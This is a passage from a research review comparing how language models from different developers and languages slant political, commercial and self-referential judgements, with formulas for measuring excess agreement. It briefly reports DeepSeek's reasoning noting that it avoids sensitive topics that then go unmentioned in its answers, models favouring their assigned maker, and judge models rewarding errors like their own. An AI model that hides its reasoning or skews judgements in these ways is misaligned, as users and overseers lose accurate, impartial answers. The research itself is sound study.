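Region and language are hard to separate in these data. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, while many Western models also answered in French and Spanish, so part of the gap between Russian and Western models may come from language. One comparison in the study deliberately varies both, with Chinese models questioned in Chinese and American models in English. The American models were much more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while the people the Chinese models were much more favorable to were mostly Soviet, North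 Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Comparisons within one country are better evidence that the developer matters, because they hold the language fixed. Among American models questioned in English, Google's Gemini was significantly more favourable to people with progressive values. xAI's Grok was more favourable to people who stand for national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. These differences are compatible with Rozado's finding that all twenty chat models, including Grok, leaned left, since models can lean the same way by different amounts.

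Models from Chinese developers also differed from each other. Alibaba's Qwen favoured people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's Wenxiaoyan favoured those associated with central planning. One of the two was more favourable to the United States and Europe, relative to China and Russia, than the Chinese average, and the other was less so. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the Chinese market and Alibaba for an international one.

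### What the charts leave out

The charts of regions and languages cannot show how large these differences are compared with what the models have in common. Before drawing them, the researchers subtracted the average score for each tag, and then each group's general tendency to score high or low. Let m(g, t) be the average score that group g gives to people with tag t, on a scale from 0 (very negative) to 1 (very positive). The charts plot

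c(g, t) = m(g, t) − m(·, t) − m(g, ·) + m(·, ·),

where a dot stands for an average over all groups or all tags. As Buyl and colleagues (2024) note in the preprint, the values for any one tag therefore add up to zero. If all groups admired human rights advocates equally, the chart would show zero for every group, just as it would if all of them despised human rights advocates equally.

Two invented cases show the problem.

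| | Human rights advocates | People involved in corruption |
|---|---|---|
| Case 1, group A | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Case 1, group B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Case 2, group A | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Case 2, group B | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both cases produce the same chart, with group A at +0.02 for human rights and −0.02 for corruption, and group B at −0.02 for human rights and +0.02 for corruption. But the two groups agree almost completely about whom to admire in case 1 and disagree in case 2.

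The researchers had good reason to centre the scores, because all models rate certain tags higher than others and models use the scale differently. The German model Teuken, for example, often answered "very negative". Centring makes differences between models visible, and the study shows convincingly that they exist. But its map of all the models has the same limitation as the charts. The map's main axis, from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounts for 54.7% of the variance that remains after centring, not of the total. The comparison of individual people uses uncentred scores but lists only the twenty largest gaps in each direction among almost 4,000 people.

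The uncentred scores suggest considerable agreement. Most models gave mainly positive ratings and few negative ones, and every model rated Nicholas Winton, who rescued Jewish children before the Second World War, as very positive in every language in which it was tested. *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026) quotes the co-author Tijl De Bie as saying that the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" but could matter given how many people will use the models. Comparing agreement with disagreement would require splitting the variance of the uncentred scores into a part shared by the models and a part particular to each.

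Other researchers who compare models' absolute positions tend to find them close together. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) cites a study that placed 96.3% of models in the libertarian-left quarter of the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire. Models in the same quarter can still differ in the ways Buyl and colleagues describe, so this result doesn't contradict theirs.

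### Ratings of world leaders

In *Do language models favor their home countries?*, Chang, Weener and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral to rate six leaders from 1 to 5 on domestic policy, international relations, human rights and the environment. The reported ratings are uncentred, so they show both where the models agree and where they disagree. All four models rated Emmanuel Macron, Joe Biden and Volodymyr Zelenskyy favourably overall, and Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump unfavourably.

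The three Western models rated Xi Jinping negatively, while DeepSeek rated him favourably except on human rights, where its ratings were slightly below neutral. DeepSeek rated Xi higher when asked in Chinese than in English. In its written reasoning about him, it routinely mentioned avoiding "sensitive topics" such as Taiwan and Xinjiang, and these topics did not come up in its final answers. DeepSeek also rated Putin less harshly than the other models did.

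DeepSeek consistently rated Macron above Xi, and not every model favoured its own side. Mistral, which is French, rated Macron no higher than the others did, and Grok was very positive about Zelenskyy when xAI's owner, Elon Musk, was not. GPT and DeepSeek gave different overall verdicts on one leader out of six, but that difference matters a great deal to anyone asking about China. The researchers also found that, for both models, a more favourable view of a leader went with more agreement with false claims that flattered that leader.

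### Brands, universities and cities

Models from different countries differ less in their commercial recommendations than one might expect. In March 2025, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 2,070 questions in English for *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026). The questions covered ten topics and imitated nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or concerned about the environment. GPT-4o then extracted the top five recommendations from each answer. The table shows each model's most frequent recommendation and the share of its answers that included it.

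| Topic | Gemini | GPT | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric cars | Tesla (91%) | Tesla (92%) | Tesla (89%) |
| Hotel chains | Marriott (64%) | Marriott (77%) | Marriott (43%) |
| Running shoes | Brooks (70%) | Nike (86%) | Nike (73%) |
| Telecom services | Verizon (88%) | T-Mobile (93%) | Verizon (86%) |
| Laptops | Lenovo (70%) | Dell (85%) | Dell (82%) |
| Smartphones | Samsung (91%) | Samsung (97%) | Samsung (100%) |
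| Travel destinations | US (33%) | US (49%) | US (32%) |
| Universities | Stanford (85%) | Stanford (64%) | Stanford (48%) |
| Weekend cities | Asheville (31%) | Portland (28%) | Paris (51%) |
| Wine countries | France (90%) | US (86%) | France (100%) |

The two American models, GPT and Gemini, have the same favourite brand in five of the ten topics. DeepSeek, the Chinese model, shares its favourite with GPT in seven topics and with Gemini in seven. A shopper who asked one American model for its top brand was thus no more likely to get a different answer from DeepSeek than from the other American model.

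Rienecker and colleagues emphasize a difference in the whole set of recommendations, where DeepSeek tilts less towards the United States. They measure the tilt against Europe for each kind of user as

log[(n_US + 0.5) / (n_Europe + 0.5)],

where n is the number of recommendations from each region, and average it over the nine kinds of user. Zero means that the two regions appear equally often, and 1 means that American names appear about 2.7 times as often. Across the eight topics that have such scores, the average is 2.5 for Gemini, 2.1 for GPT and 1.4 for DeepSeek.

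Weekend trips account for much of this gap. Gemini scored 3.86 on that topic, or roughly 47 American cities for every European one, while DeepSeek scored −1.00, favouring European cities. Without weekend trips, the averages are 2.3, 2.2 and 1.8. When American names are compared with Asian ones, dropping the same topic leaves Gemini and DeepSeek both at 1.9. A good weekend destination depends on where the user lives, so the models may have differed more in where they assumed the user was than in their opinion of the cities. On universities, DeepSeek favoured American over European institutions slightly more than either American model did.

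### Grok in the Swedish election

More recent evidence also suggests that a developer's country is a poor guide to how different its model will be. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested six current models shortly before Sweden's election in September 2026. Each model wrote Swedish texts, such as speeches and policy briefs, about 107 policy proposals, with 77 writing tasks for each proposal. Gemini 2.5 Flash then classified every text on a scale from entirely in favour (+2) to entirely against (−2). A model's position on a proposal is its average score on the neutrally worded tasks. The study measures opinions about policies, which are related to but distinct from opinions about the parties and politicians who support them.

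The table shows how closely each model's positions correlate with those of the other five on average, and how far apart the positions are.

| Model | Average correlation | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.823 | 0.236 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.822 | 0.238 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.807 | 0.257 |
| Mistral Large | 0.786 | 0.256 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 0.773 | 0.426 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.627 | 0.354 |

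DeepSeek's opinions are close to those of the Western models, while the American model Grok is the outlier. Including Grok lowers the other models' average correlations. Without it, the other five correlate with one another at about 0.85 on average.

Grok differed most on migration, crime and gender. It scored +1.22 on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, while the other models averaged −0.03. It scored −0.46 on introducing a third legal gender, while the others averaged +0.83. On many other proposals, Grok leaned the same way as the other models, but more strongly. For instance, it scored +1.36 on banning burqas and niqabs in public, against +0.54 for the others.

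GPT ordered the proposals similarly to most other models, but it wrote balanced texts more often. Most of its texts were balanced on 77 of the 107 proposals, which explains its large average distance. A user who wants a second opinion might find GPT more cautious than Claude but not in favor of different policies.

Some of the correlation may come from how the tasks were worded. No model wrote mainly against any of the 107 proposals when the wording was neutral, which suggests that the tasks led models to write in support, perhaps more for some proposals than for others. Two human coders have not yet finished checking Gemini's classifications.

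The models varied less in the comparison with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. All six were numerically closest to the Social Democrats, although Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates. None of the differences in distance between parties was statistically significant for any model after correction for the number of comparisons.

### The language of the question

A single model can also give different political answers in different languages. According to *We're Cooked!* (2026), Walker and Timoneda found that GPT's output was more conservative in the languages of conservative societies. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* cites a finding that Google's former chatbot Bard refused to answer 90% of questions about Putin in Russian but only 19% in English. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), Bladon concludes that the language of the prompt amplifies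 a geopolitical bias that begins in post-training.

The effect varies between models. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compares answers to a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Mistral Large's answers shifted reliably with the language, while Qwen 2.5's showed no clear shift. When the researchers gave the models an Argentine political identity, such as Peronist or libertarian, Qwen's answers did shift for some identities, and Mistral's earlier shifts did not reappear. Two models that agree in English may therefore disagree in Spanish, which a test in one language with one set of instructions will not reveal.

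The entity-swap audit, by contrast, found that models favoured the same groups in English, Russian and Chinese. The difference in results may come from the task. The audit gave models a sentence to judge, while a model describing a politician from scratch has to choose which facts to mention, which gives the language more room to affect the answer.

### Favouring the model's own maker

Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, found that models favoured the company that matched the identity given in their instructions, rather than the company that had actually made them. If each model instead favoured its real maker, models from different developers would disagree about those companies.

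In one test, models had to put one of two names next to each word in a list of good and bad words, such as "love" and "war". On the public website, GPT-4o paired its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones about 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. Through the API, the interface that programmers use, the figures were 51% and 53%, roughly what chance would produce.

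The likely reason is an instruction on the website that tells the model it is ChatGPT. When the researchers added a similar line to the API version, the preference returned. When they told the model it was Gemini or Claude, it preferred that name instead. They repeated the test with companies and their chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The table shows how often the pairings favoured the first name in each comparison.

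| Model | Comparison | Told its real identity | Told it is the rival's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 91% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74% | 13% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Pichai | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Amodei | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
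| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

The identity assigned to a model almost entirely determines which company it favours. Identity matters less for chief executives, because both developers' models favour Pichai over Altman whatever identity they are assigned. Lehr and colleagues suggest that this shared preference reflects how well known each person is.

The effect carries over to decisions but is small there. In one test, GPT-4o rated the safety of medical chatbots on a seven-point scale. When told it was ChatGPT, it rated a GPT-powered chatbot 4.77 and a Gemini-powered one 4.61. When told it was Gemini, it rated them 4.57 and 5.12. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased made little difference in most such tests.

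A hospital that asks two vendors' assistants which vendor to choose may therefore get two different answers, but the disagreement is not evidence about the products. The hospital could remove much of the effect by using versions without an assigned identity. That worked for GPT-4o, which could not reliably identify itself, but it may not work for newer models that can.

### Famous names and thin evidence

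Current models from three developers also react differently when a text contains little information. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna on short texts they had written about ordinary people who shared names with 995 public figures. They compared the results with those for the same texts under other names. The models had to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and to answer that they could not determine anything else.

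When a text about someone with a famous person's name contradicted what the models knew about the famous person, such as by describing a film star's namesake as a plumber in Winnipeg, all three models followed the text. They differed when the text left such facts out, as in a sentence about someone who had joined a choir. Wang and Song report an effect in these cases only for GPT-5.6 Luna, which filled in the famous person's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often than it did for an invented name, and their age group 14.9 points more often.

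The researchers also had the models rate job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10. When the profile described only hobbies, a famous name raised the average rating by 0.22 points with GPT-5.6 Luna and by 0.28 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. They report no such increase for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Given the same profile, one model filled in missing facts and raised the rating, another only raised the rating, and the third did neither.

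These results seem to conflict with the entity-swap audit, where names shifted judgements even though the sentence alone determined the answer. But the audit measured shifts in probability, while Wang and Song counted final labels and used much newer models.

An employer who sends an application with little detail to two of these models may get different ratings for a reason unrelated to the applicant's merits. When Wang and Song hid the name, or added a sentence warning that the applicant might share a name with someone famous, the models stopped filling in remembered facts, but both measures also affected how the models labelled gender.

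## Separating excess agreement from expected agreement

In the Swedish election study, the positions of all the models except Grok correlated with one another at about 0.85. Models that had learned from entirely different text would also agree on a good deal, so the correlation alone doesn't show that these models share a slant. To tell whether models agree more than expected, researchers need to estimate how much independent models would agree. Most work on this uses exam questions with known answers, and the methods need some changes before they can be applied to opinions.

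### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They are both right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so they agree whenever both are wrong, which brings their total agreement to 68%. For two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂, the expected agreement is

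p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If both models improve to 95% accuracy, still with no link between them, they will agree on 90.5% of the questions. Raw agreement therefore rises as models get better. On one leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, the two models' accuracy and whether they came from the same company explained 87% of the variation in raw agreement between pairs.

### Four measures

The simplest measure of agreement is rank correlation, such as Kendall's τ. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) used it to compare 16 models' ratings of school mathematics lessons with experts' ratings, because a harsh rater and a lenient one can still agree perfectly on which of two lessons is better. The implied baseline is zero, but two models that both rank medical journals accurately will score far above zero for that reason alone.

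A second measure leaves out correct answers and looks only at questions that both models get wrong. With A₁ and A₂ as the two models' answers and K as the number of options, it compares

q = P(A₁ = A₂ | both wrong)

with the average of 1/(K − 1), the agreement that would result if each model picked a wrong option at random. With four options, chance agreement is 1/3. With two options it is 1, since there is only one way to be wrong, so the measure is useless for yes-or-no questions.

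When the answers are ratings, researchers can subtract a human rating h from each model's rating x and correlate what remains:

r = corr(x₁ − h, x₂ − h).

Kim and colleagues separated excess agreement from expected agreement for 20 models that scored, from 1 to 10, how well résumés fitted job descriptions. The researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs by hand. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

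This measure has a weakness, which is that any error in the human rating enters both differences. If the two models' errors each have variance v, the human error has variance w, and all three errors are unrelated, the correlation is

r = w / (v + w).

If the human ratings were as noisy as the models', two unrelated models would score 0.5. They would reach 0.65 if the human ratings had nearly twice the models' error variance. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that fit for a job is partly a matter of taste, so some of the 0.65 probably comes from noise in the human ratings.

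Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, propose a measure that uses the probabilities a model assigns to each option. They start from error consistency, a measure from research on image recognition:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected from their accuracies, as in the 68% example. Error consistency is 0 when the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 when they agree completely. But it counts two different wrong answers as agreement and doesn't account for the models' confidence.

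Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), keeps the formula for κ and redefines its two ingredients. Observed agreement becomes the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew an answer at random from its own probabilities:

c_obs = average over questions of Σₒ p₁(o) · p₂(o),

where the sum runs over the options o. With p̄₁ and p̄₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, expected agreement becomes

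c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) · average of 1/(K − 1).

Goel and colleagues illustrate this with two questions that have options A and B. A is correct on the first and B on the second. One model gives A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models choose A each time, so they are right together once and wrong together once, and error consistency is a perfect 1 even though their probabilities differ. Observed agreement is 0.66 on the first question and 0.56 on the second, or 0.61 on average. Each model gives the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. CAPA is (0.61 − 0.505) / (1 − 0.505) = 0.21.

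### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim and colleagues applied the both-wrong measure to two public leaderboards. One, from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, covers mostly open-weight models. The other, Stanford University's Helm, also includes many proprietary models.

| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both are wrong | 0.42 | 0.60 |
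| Agreement expected by chance | 0.127 | 0.33 |
| Pairs of models above chance | 100% | 97.5% |

The chance level is lower on Hugging Face because most of its questions have ten options, while Helm's have four.

They then used a regression to find which pairs agree most. On Helm, it predicts agreement of 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. A shared company adds only 0.02. If the companies differ but both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average, the prediction rises to 0.74. On Hugging Face, the same gain in accuracy adds 0.05, less than a shared company (0.07) or a shared base architecture (0.08). Higher accuracy thus predicts more agreement on both leaderboards, but it is a stronger predictor than shared origins only on Helm.

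Goel and colleagues found a similar trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

Both studies assume that a model without the right answer is equally likely to choose any of the wrong ones, but real exam questions often contain a tempting wrong answer. Suppose that, on a question with four options, 75% of all mistakes fall on the same wrong option and the rest are split evenly between the other two. Two independent models that both err will then agree 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the time, almost exactly the Helm average. Tempting answers might also explain part of the trend with accuracy, because the questions that two good models both get wrong are likely to be the ones with the most tempting wrong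 answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that some questions are harder than others and some wrong answers are closer to being right.

Traps can't explain the agreement between every pair of models. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which made up about 22% of the test. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models, but agreement this close suggests that they are connected.

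### Adding question difficulty

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) present the strongest challenge to these findings in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*. Nikhil Garg also co-wrote the leaderboard study. When they reanalysed leaderboard data with a null model that lets questions differ in difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared.

Suppose that half of the questions are so easy that both of the models with 80% accuracy always get them right, and that each model independently answers the other half correctly 60% of the time. Their overall accuracy is still 80%. They agree on all the easy questions and on 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the hard ones, or 76% overall. The formula that uses only accuracy predicts 68%, so error consistency would be (0.76 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.25, even though the excess agreement comes only from some questions being easier than others.

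For two equally good and independent models with a probability p of answering a given yes-or-no question correctly, the expected agreement is

1 − 2p̄(1 − p̄) + 2 Var(p),

where p̄ is the average of p over the questions and Var(p) is its variance. The terms before the variance give the familiar 68%. In the example, p is 1 for half of the questions and 0.6 for the other half, so the variance is 0.04 and it adds 8 percentage points. The more the questions differ in difficulty, the more agreement independent models will show.

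Jo and colleagues estimate difficulty with item response theory, a method that exam designers use to separate the skill of the student from the difficulty of the question. The probability that model j answers item i correctly is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ),

where Φ is again the standard normal cumulative distribution function, θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is higher for easier items, and aᵢ is how strongly ability matters for that item. A computer program chooses the values that best fit the whole table of right and wrong answers. The researchers subtract each predicted probability from the actual result (1 for right, 0 for wrong) and correlate these residuals between models. If two models still tend to succeed and fail together, they agree more than ability and difficulty predict.

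This analysis covered 72 models from Helm and 451 from Hugging Face. When every item was given the same difficulty, the residuals correlated strongly, as in the earlier studies. When each item had its own difficulty, the correlations fell sharply, and some went from strongly positive to slightly negative.

Goel and colleagues had also considered difficulty and concluded that it mattered little. They grouped questions by how many models answered them correctly and found about the same average CAPA in each group, with a slight rise for the hardest questions. The two findings can both be true because Goel and colleagues were asking why better models are more alike, while Jo and colleagues ask how much similarity is left once every item has its own difficulty.

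In the main analysis, Jo and colleagues treat each answer option as a separate item. A model gets an item right if it chooses a correct option or doesn't choose a wrong one. A wrong option that most models choose therefore counts as a difficult item, and agreement on it no longer counts as excess. That is reasonable if the option would mislead any careful reader, but if models choose it because many web pages repeat the same myth, the method removes the shared error that researchers were looking for. Treating each question as a single item gave similar results, so the same doubt applies to questions that most models get wrong.

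Studies of judge models have the opposite problem because their baselines often ignore differences in item difficulty. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If the judges were independent and the items equally hard, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges disagreed with the human label on 38, 8 and 4 items in three datasets, again with fewer than one expected. The paper notes that differences in difficulty could also produce such clusters.

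Nine independent judges could all fail on about 50 of the 1,000 items, but the items would have to be very odd. It would happen if 80 of them were so hard that each judge got them wrong 95% of the time. A judge that guessed at random would do better than that. Items with such a high failure rate must mislead all the judges, or else the human labels are wrong.

An independent test also found little excess agreement once the baseline included model ability and question difficulty. Ali (2026, *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*) gave 24 models the same 500 questions and looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. The largest pattern came mainly from Meta's small Llama-3.2-1B, which answered "A" in 81% of its replies. Ali then reordered the options and counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four arrangements.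 The remaining excess was marginal, and it disappeared when Ali kept only one model from each set of close relatives, such as Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. The test conflicts with the leaderboard findings less than it seems to, because it records only whether an answer is right, not whether two models chose the same wrong answer.

### Similar models hide their own agreement

The second result from Jo and colleagues complicates the first. Nobody knows in advance how hard a question is, so the method has to infer difficulty from the models' answers. If all the models share a blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard.

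They demonstrated this with OpenAI's models on Helm, which presumably share much of their design and training. When the analysis included only these models, their residuals hardly correlated. Correlations among them appeared as they added models from other developers. If every OpenAI model misses a question, the question looks impossible until the analysis includes another developer's model that gets it right.

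In a second, more controlled experiment, the researchers trained 57 simple models to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees, and the rest were neural networks and logistic regressions. The random forests seemed independent of one another when analysed alone. Their similarity showed when the researchers added the other kinds of model, along with 25 artificial ones whose answers did not depend on the question.

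They also prove a general version of this result. Let h measure how varied the models and questions are in the fitted null model, taking the direction in which they vary least. If two sets of abilities and difficulties give predictions that differ by at most a small amount ε, then, apart from changes that leave every prediction the same, the sets themselves can differ by at most

C · ε / √h,

where C is a constant. When h is small, very different abilities and difficulties fit the data almost equally well, so the data cannot settle how much agreement is excess.

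This leaves two possible explanations for the Helm result. The models may be nearly independent once difficulty is taken into account, or they may be so alike that the analysis cannot detect their similarity. To investigate, Jo and colleagues fitted a null model with two kinds of ability instead of one. On Helm, the models fell along a single line that closely followed overall accuracy, which is compatible with both explanations. On Hugging Face, the models formed two clusters that didn't match accuracy or strength in particular subjects, but tended to match developer and model family. The researchers conclude that there is some monoculture on Hugging Face, but do not decide between the two explanations for Helm.

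### Choosing a null model

Jo and colleagues prove that a sufficiently flexible null model can explain any amount of agreement, so a more complicated null model won't settle the question. For example, even if two models give identical answers to everything, a null model can describe them as independent by assuming that each question is one both always get right or both always get wrong. In their data, the unexplained correlations shrank towards zero as they increased the number of abilities in the null model to 64.

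The choice of null model therefore has to come from a view about which kinds of agreement are unobjectionable. Jo and colleagues advise researchers to choose on theoretical grounds, and to use diverse models and questions and justify their selection. Researchers should then repeat the analysis with every null model that seems reasonable. A result that holds under all of them is fairly safe. Otherwise, researchers should look for an explanation, as with the two clusters on Hugging Face.

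By this standard, the finding that models from different developers share more mistakes than expected is weaker than it looked in 2025. It holds if all questions are equally hard and all wrong answers equally plausible, but those assumptions are unrealistic. The evidence for excess agreement among related models is stronger.

### Opinions have no answer key

Part of this carries over to opinions directly. If two models each describe 80% of politicians favourably, and there is no link between their choices, they will give the same verdict on 68% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure for comparing people who fill in the same survey, makes this correction. It has the same form as error consistency, but its expected agreement is

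c_exp = Σₖ m₁(k) · m₂(k),

where m₁(k) and m₂(k) are the shares of all names to which the two models give verdict k. Goel and colleagues reject kappa for exam questions because it takes no account of accuracy. For opinions, where accuracy is often undefined, that is no drawback.

Question difficulty is harder to adapt from exams to opinions. Its counterpart is a company's general reputation among the models. Comparison with a null model that has a separate reputation for each company would show no excess agreement even if every model unfairly disliked the same company, because the dislike would count as a property of the company. The shared reputation is the thing to measure, unlike exam difficulty, which interferes with the measurement.

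A better approach is to split each rating into parts. Let y(e, d) be the rating that developer d's model gives to the named party e:

y(e, d) = μ + a(e) + b(d) + r(e, d).

Here μ is the overall average, a(e) is how far the models' average rating of party e lies above or below it, b(d) is how lenient or harsh the developer's model is in general, and r(e, d) is the remainder. If V_a, V_b and V_r are the variances of these three parts, the shared fraction is

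S = V_a / (V_a + V_b + V_r).

A value near 1 means the rating depends almost entirely on who is being rated, while a value near 0 means it depends on which model is asked or on chance. The centred charts of Buyl and colleagues plot only r, averaged over groups.

Take an invented example in which models from three developers rate four companies from 0 to 10.

| Company | Developer 1 | Developer 2 | Developer 3 | Average |
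|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Average | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

Developer 1's model is one point more lenient than average and developer 3's is one point harsher. From the averages alone, we would expect developer 1's model to give company A 5 + 3 + 1 = 9. It gives 10, so the remainder is 1. The squares of all twelve remainders add up to 8. Dividing this by (4 − 1) × (3 − 1) = 6, the number of remainders that are free to vary, gives V_r = 1.33.

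The company averages (8, 6, 4 and 2) have a variance of 6.67. A little of this is chance, because each average contains a third of the remainder's variance, so V_a = 6.67 − 1.33/3 = 6.22. In the same way, the developer averages have a variance of 1, and V_b = 1 − 1.33/4 = 0.67. The shared fraction is

S = 6.22 / (6.22 + 0.67 + 1.33) = 0.76.

About three quarters of the variation in these ratings is common to the three developers. Someone who only wants to rank the companies can ignore general harshness (V_b), which raises the common share to 6.22 / 7.56 = 0.82, roughly the correlation to expect between two of the developers' ratings.

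The result depends on which companies are in the table. Without A and D, the best and the worst, the shared fraction falls to 0.50 (counting a slightly negative estimate of V_b as zero). Similarly, a list of countries that runs from Sweden to North Korea will make models look more alike than a list of middle-income countries. A bank should therefore calculate the shared fraction for the kind of borrower it assesses.

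One rating per cell also can't separate real disagreement from noise, because the remainder, r, contains both. To separate them, researchers need to ask each model the question several times in different words. If developer 3's model rates company D at 0 every time, it has a distinctive opinion. If the rating moves between 0 and 4, much of the remainder is noise, and the shared fraction understates how similar the models' stable opinions are.

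Hardy and Kim did a larger split of this kind for the errors in their lesson ratings. They squared the difference between each model's rating and a measure of how much the teacher's pupils had learned, then divided the variation in these errors among the lesson, the aspect of teaching, the model and the prompt. The choice of model and prompt reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation, so switching to another developer's model would have changed little. Some of the shared error comes from noise in the measure of learning, because every model's ratings of a teacher are compared with the same figure.

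### Three baselines for opinions

Some of the agreement that the shared fraction measures may be justified. To find the excess, researchers have to compare the part that the models share, a(e), with something outside the models.

Human ratings are the obvious baseline. Suppose experts rate the four invented companies A, B, C and D at 6, 6, 4 and 4. The models' averages match the experts' for B and C, but are two points higher for A and two points lower for D. Only the differences for A and D count as a possible shared slant.

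Studies that make such comparisons tend to find that models resemble each other more than they resemble people. In the lesson study, different models' ratings correlated much more strongly with one another than with the experts'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for models that grade work against written criteria. It says that its data cannot separate the possible causes, which include shared training, unwritten conventions that the human raters followed, and disagreement among those raters.

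Noise in the human ratings could by itself make models agree more with each other than with people. Suppose two models and a person all have the same underlying opinions, but noise makes up 10% of the variance in each model's ratings and 50% in the person's. The models' ratings will correlate with each other at 0.90 and with the person's at √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.67. Averaging several people's ratings reduces the noise, and comparing those people's ratings with each other shows how large it is.

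Researchers also have to decide whose ratings to use because, as Jo and colleagues note, a human baseline reflects a particular population. American and Chinese raters, for example, would give different baselines for Xi Jinping. Experts can also be wrong. Hardy and Kim found that the models closest to the expert ratings were no better, and often worse, at identifying the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned more.

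When the text settles the question, the evidence in it provides a firmer baseline. In an entity swap, a rater who relied only on the sentence would give every name the same score, so a(e) would be zero. Any variation in a(e) beyond noise is therefore excess agreement, and measuring it requires neither a human panel nor an estimate of difficulty. The sixteen-model audit collected the data for such a split, but its results by group do not include a shared fraction. This baseline can't be used when models are asked which newspaper is more trustworthy, or when they write free-form portraits of politicians. For free text in general, Jo and colleagues say it is still unclear what a suitable null model would be.

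The remaining option is to compare models with other models. This is easy, but it can't reveal a slant that all of them share. OpenAI's models, for the same reason, seemed independent when the analysis included no other developer's models. A study of opinions about Chinese companies that includes only American models may miss a common American slant. Adding Chinese models could reveal it, but adding more American ones would not help much.

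Using one model's answers as the answer key is riskier still. Kim and colleagues found that a model used this way overrates models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as right whenever it has made the same mistake. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without a key. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, including models from other developers, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

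## What shared web text contributes

Shared web text is the obvious explanation for shared opinions, because so many developers start from Common Crawl. This explanation requires different developers' corpora to contain the same pages about a company or politician, or at least pages with the same slant. Models must then pick up that slant in pretraining and keep it through post-training. Researchers have good evidence for some of these steps, but no published experiment seems to trace an opinion from a set of web pages to agreement between two developers' models.

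### How much web corpora overlap

Outsiders can't compare OpenAI's corpus with Google's, but they can compare public ones. Alrashed and Orabona (2025), in *Mix, MinHash, and Match*, did this for the main web corpora in Arabic, Turkish and Hindi. Their program looks for pages with nearly identical text. With A and B as the sets of five-character strings that occur in two pages, the similarity of the pages is

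J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

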